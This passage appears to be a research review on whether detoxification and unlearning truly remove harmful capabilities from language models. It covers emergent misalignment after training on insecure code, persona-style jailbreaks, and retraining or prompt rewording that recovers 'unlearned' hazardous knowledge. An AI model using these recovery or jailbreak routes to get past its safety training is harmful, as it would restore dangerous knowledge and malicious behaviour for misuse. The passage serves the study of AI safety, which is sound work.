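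This feature is a direction in the residual stream of one layer, whereas each toxic vector in GPT-2 is the value vector of a single neuron. It promotes tokens such as "killing", "attackers" and "assault", while GPT-2's toxic vectors mostly promote insults and swear words. The researchers also scored answers for malicious intent and for encouraging illegal or unethical acts, not for toxic wording.

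The result supports part of the argument about further training. A safety-trained model still contained a feature for malicious characters, probably from pretraining, and training on bad examples amplified it. But such training doesn't seem to make a model malicious by undoing its safety training, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became malicious to a similar degree after the same supervised training.

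The evidence about prompts is more limited. Wang and colleagues report that the toxic persona feature activates strongly on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. This is the closest evidence so far for the claim that prompts reactivate something toxic. However, a model needs to represent the character in a prompt even if it then refuses to play it. Showing that the feature causes the jailbreak would require subtracting it while the model processes the prompt and checking whether the refusal returns. The researchers subtracted the feature only in models that had already gone through bad training.

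The change was also easy to reverse. One model had become malicious after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, its rate of malicious answers was 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice for 35 steps lowered the rate to 0.5%, but the model then wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good data mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour. Training can therefore quickly reverse malicious behaviour as well as refusals, so how quickly it undoes refusals is weak evidence that safety is unusually fragile.

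In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Bad training amplified features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Adding a single feature to an aligned model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

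Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that might have produced these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. If such stories are the source, removing insulting comments from the training data would probably leave the features in place, because a story can portray a menacing villain without abusive language.

### Retraining models that seem to have forgotten

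The best-developed relearning tests come from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular information, often about weapons or cyberattacks.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal through a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a model has truly forgotten this, its weights should look no different from those of a model that learned, and then unlearned, that the year was 1949. In general, let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal is complete when

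$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it by retraining. They divide a set of unrelated facts into five groups of 157 and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrain it on four groups and test it on the fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated one did, so if the model's answers about the fifth group improve, it must still have had the information. Their measure of success is

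$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama-3-8B, and tuned each one to reduce the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. For facts learned in pretraining, including the dates of historical events, general exam knowledge and hazardous science, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

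The ratio slightly overstates the recovery because guessing alone scores 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scores 60% and the unlearned model scores 53%, the recovery rate is 88%, but the unlearned model has recovered only 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 80%. By either measure, most of the information was still in the model.

The results differed for birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. One unlearning method again left most of the information recoverable, but the other two had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so if the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays, these two methods came close to removing them.

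Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining does, and that these are easier to reverse, but they caution that they tried only one fine-tuned dataset. If they are right, refusals would be easier to erase than the toxic language they are meant to prevent, because models learn toxic language in pretraining and mostly learn to refuse in fine-tuning.

Failure to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone, since a method could hide each fact in a different way. To check how well their test detects hidden facts, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to stop giving some of them, so the first half must still have contained the information. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%. Retraining also recovered information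 from a model whose developers had specifically tried to make it resist retraining.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, restored hazardous biology knowledge simply by training on unrelated data, which brought performance back almost to its level before unlearning. Prompts alone could also recover some of the knowledge. Rewording a question, or showing the model five examples first, sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold.

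The argument about toxic parameters lacks this kind of evidence. Training had made the knowledge harder to reach, but an ordinary prompt still retrieved it. However, accuracy can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or lower, which is worse than guessing on a question with four options. The unlearned model may often have failed to give a valid answer, in which case part of the gain came from getting it to answer properly.

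Unlearning research still has this problem. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods, notes that methods applied while a model runs may suppress its output without changing the underlying representation. It also says methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions show how much knowledge remains in it.

### Retraining tests for toxicity

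These tests don't transfer directly to toxic language. Deeb and Roger's method needs independent facts, and they say it can't evaluate the unlearning of general abilities such as coding. Writing insults is closer to an ability than a set of facts. A model trained on 600 insults would learn to write others, whether or not it had ever been able to before.

Some toxic language does resemble facts, however, because nobody can work out an unfamiliar slur from other slurs. One could therefore detoxify a model, retrain it on insults containing half the slurs on a list, and check whether it begins to use the other half. If it did, detoxification would have hidden those slurs rather than removed them. The test would be less informative about contempt or threats, which need no special vocabulary. *Shadow Alignment* came close to such a test by showing that training on other kinds of harmful answers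 made chat models more hateful.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes a general theory of why such behaviour returns, comparing a language model to an elastic material. In this theory, a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution of outputs ("resistance"), and the further alignment has moved it from that distribution, the faster it moves back when training reverses direction ("rebound").

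The theory treats training as data compression, in which a model finds shorter descriptions of the text it sees. Models train on far more pretraining data than alignment data. If a model learned from a trillion words in pretraining and ten million in alignment, the ratio would be 100,000 to one. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, the original experiments found that reversing alignment gave a lower training loss than initially aligning a model. Larger models also rebounded more strongly, with performance falling quickly at first and then more slowly.

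A lower training loss does not necessarily mean easier learning, because the loss depends on how predictable the target text is, and text that resembles what the model wrote before alignment should be more predictable to it. Counting the training steps needed to reach the same behaviour would be a better comparison.

Under the elasticity theory, a model that rebounds should return to its pretrained behaviour, and only a small share of GPT-2's training text was toxic. The theory could explain why a detoxified GPT-2 returns to its old toxicity score, but not why it would exceed that score. It also doesn't require any particular toxic neurons, since the pull toward pretrained behaviour comes from everything the model learned in pretraining.

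### Distillation and filtered training data

If editing or retraining the original model leaves hidden abilities behind, a developer could train a new one by distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher". *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests whether this turns suppression into something closer to removal. The researchers suppressed Korean in one model and arithmetic skills in another, then used each as the teacher for a student with random starting weights. They retrained the suppressed models and the students to see how quickly the abilities returned, and compared them with models that had never been trained on those skills.

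The paper's conclusion is that distillation makes unlearning more robust. This is to be expected because the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions and never receives its weights, so an ability that has no effect on those predictions can't pass to the student. The method requires a lot of training, since each student received as many updates as the original model did in pretraining.

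These experiments test abilities, which are closer to toxicity than facts are. But in distillation, the student also learns whatever remains in the teacher's predictions. A student trained on the predictions of GPT-2 after DPO would learn to rank swear words nearly as high as its teacher does, so a developer would need a teacher that suppressed toxicity much more thoroughly.

Another option is to leave the unwanted material out of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies this for hazardous scientific knowledge and concludes that filtering gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. If the filter catches all of the material, the model never learns it, which avoids the problem of hidden knowledge.

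Toxicity is probably harder to filter out of training data than dangerous technical knowledge, which appears in a fairly narrow range of documents. Insults, threats and contempt appear in novels, news reports, court records and ordinary conversation. Toxicity classifiers are known to make errors and would miss some of this material, and removing all of it would take away much of what a model needs to recognise abuse.

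Even a perfect filter on the training data wouldn't stop every toxic output. A user could put a slur in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, or describe an insulting style and ask the model to imitate it. A model with general language skills could probably do both without having learned any toxic language in training.
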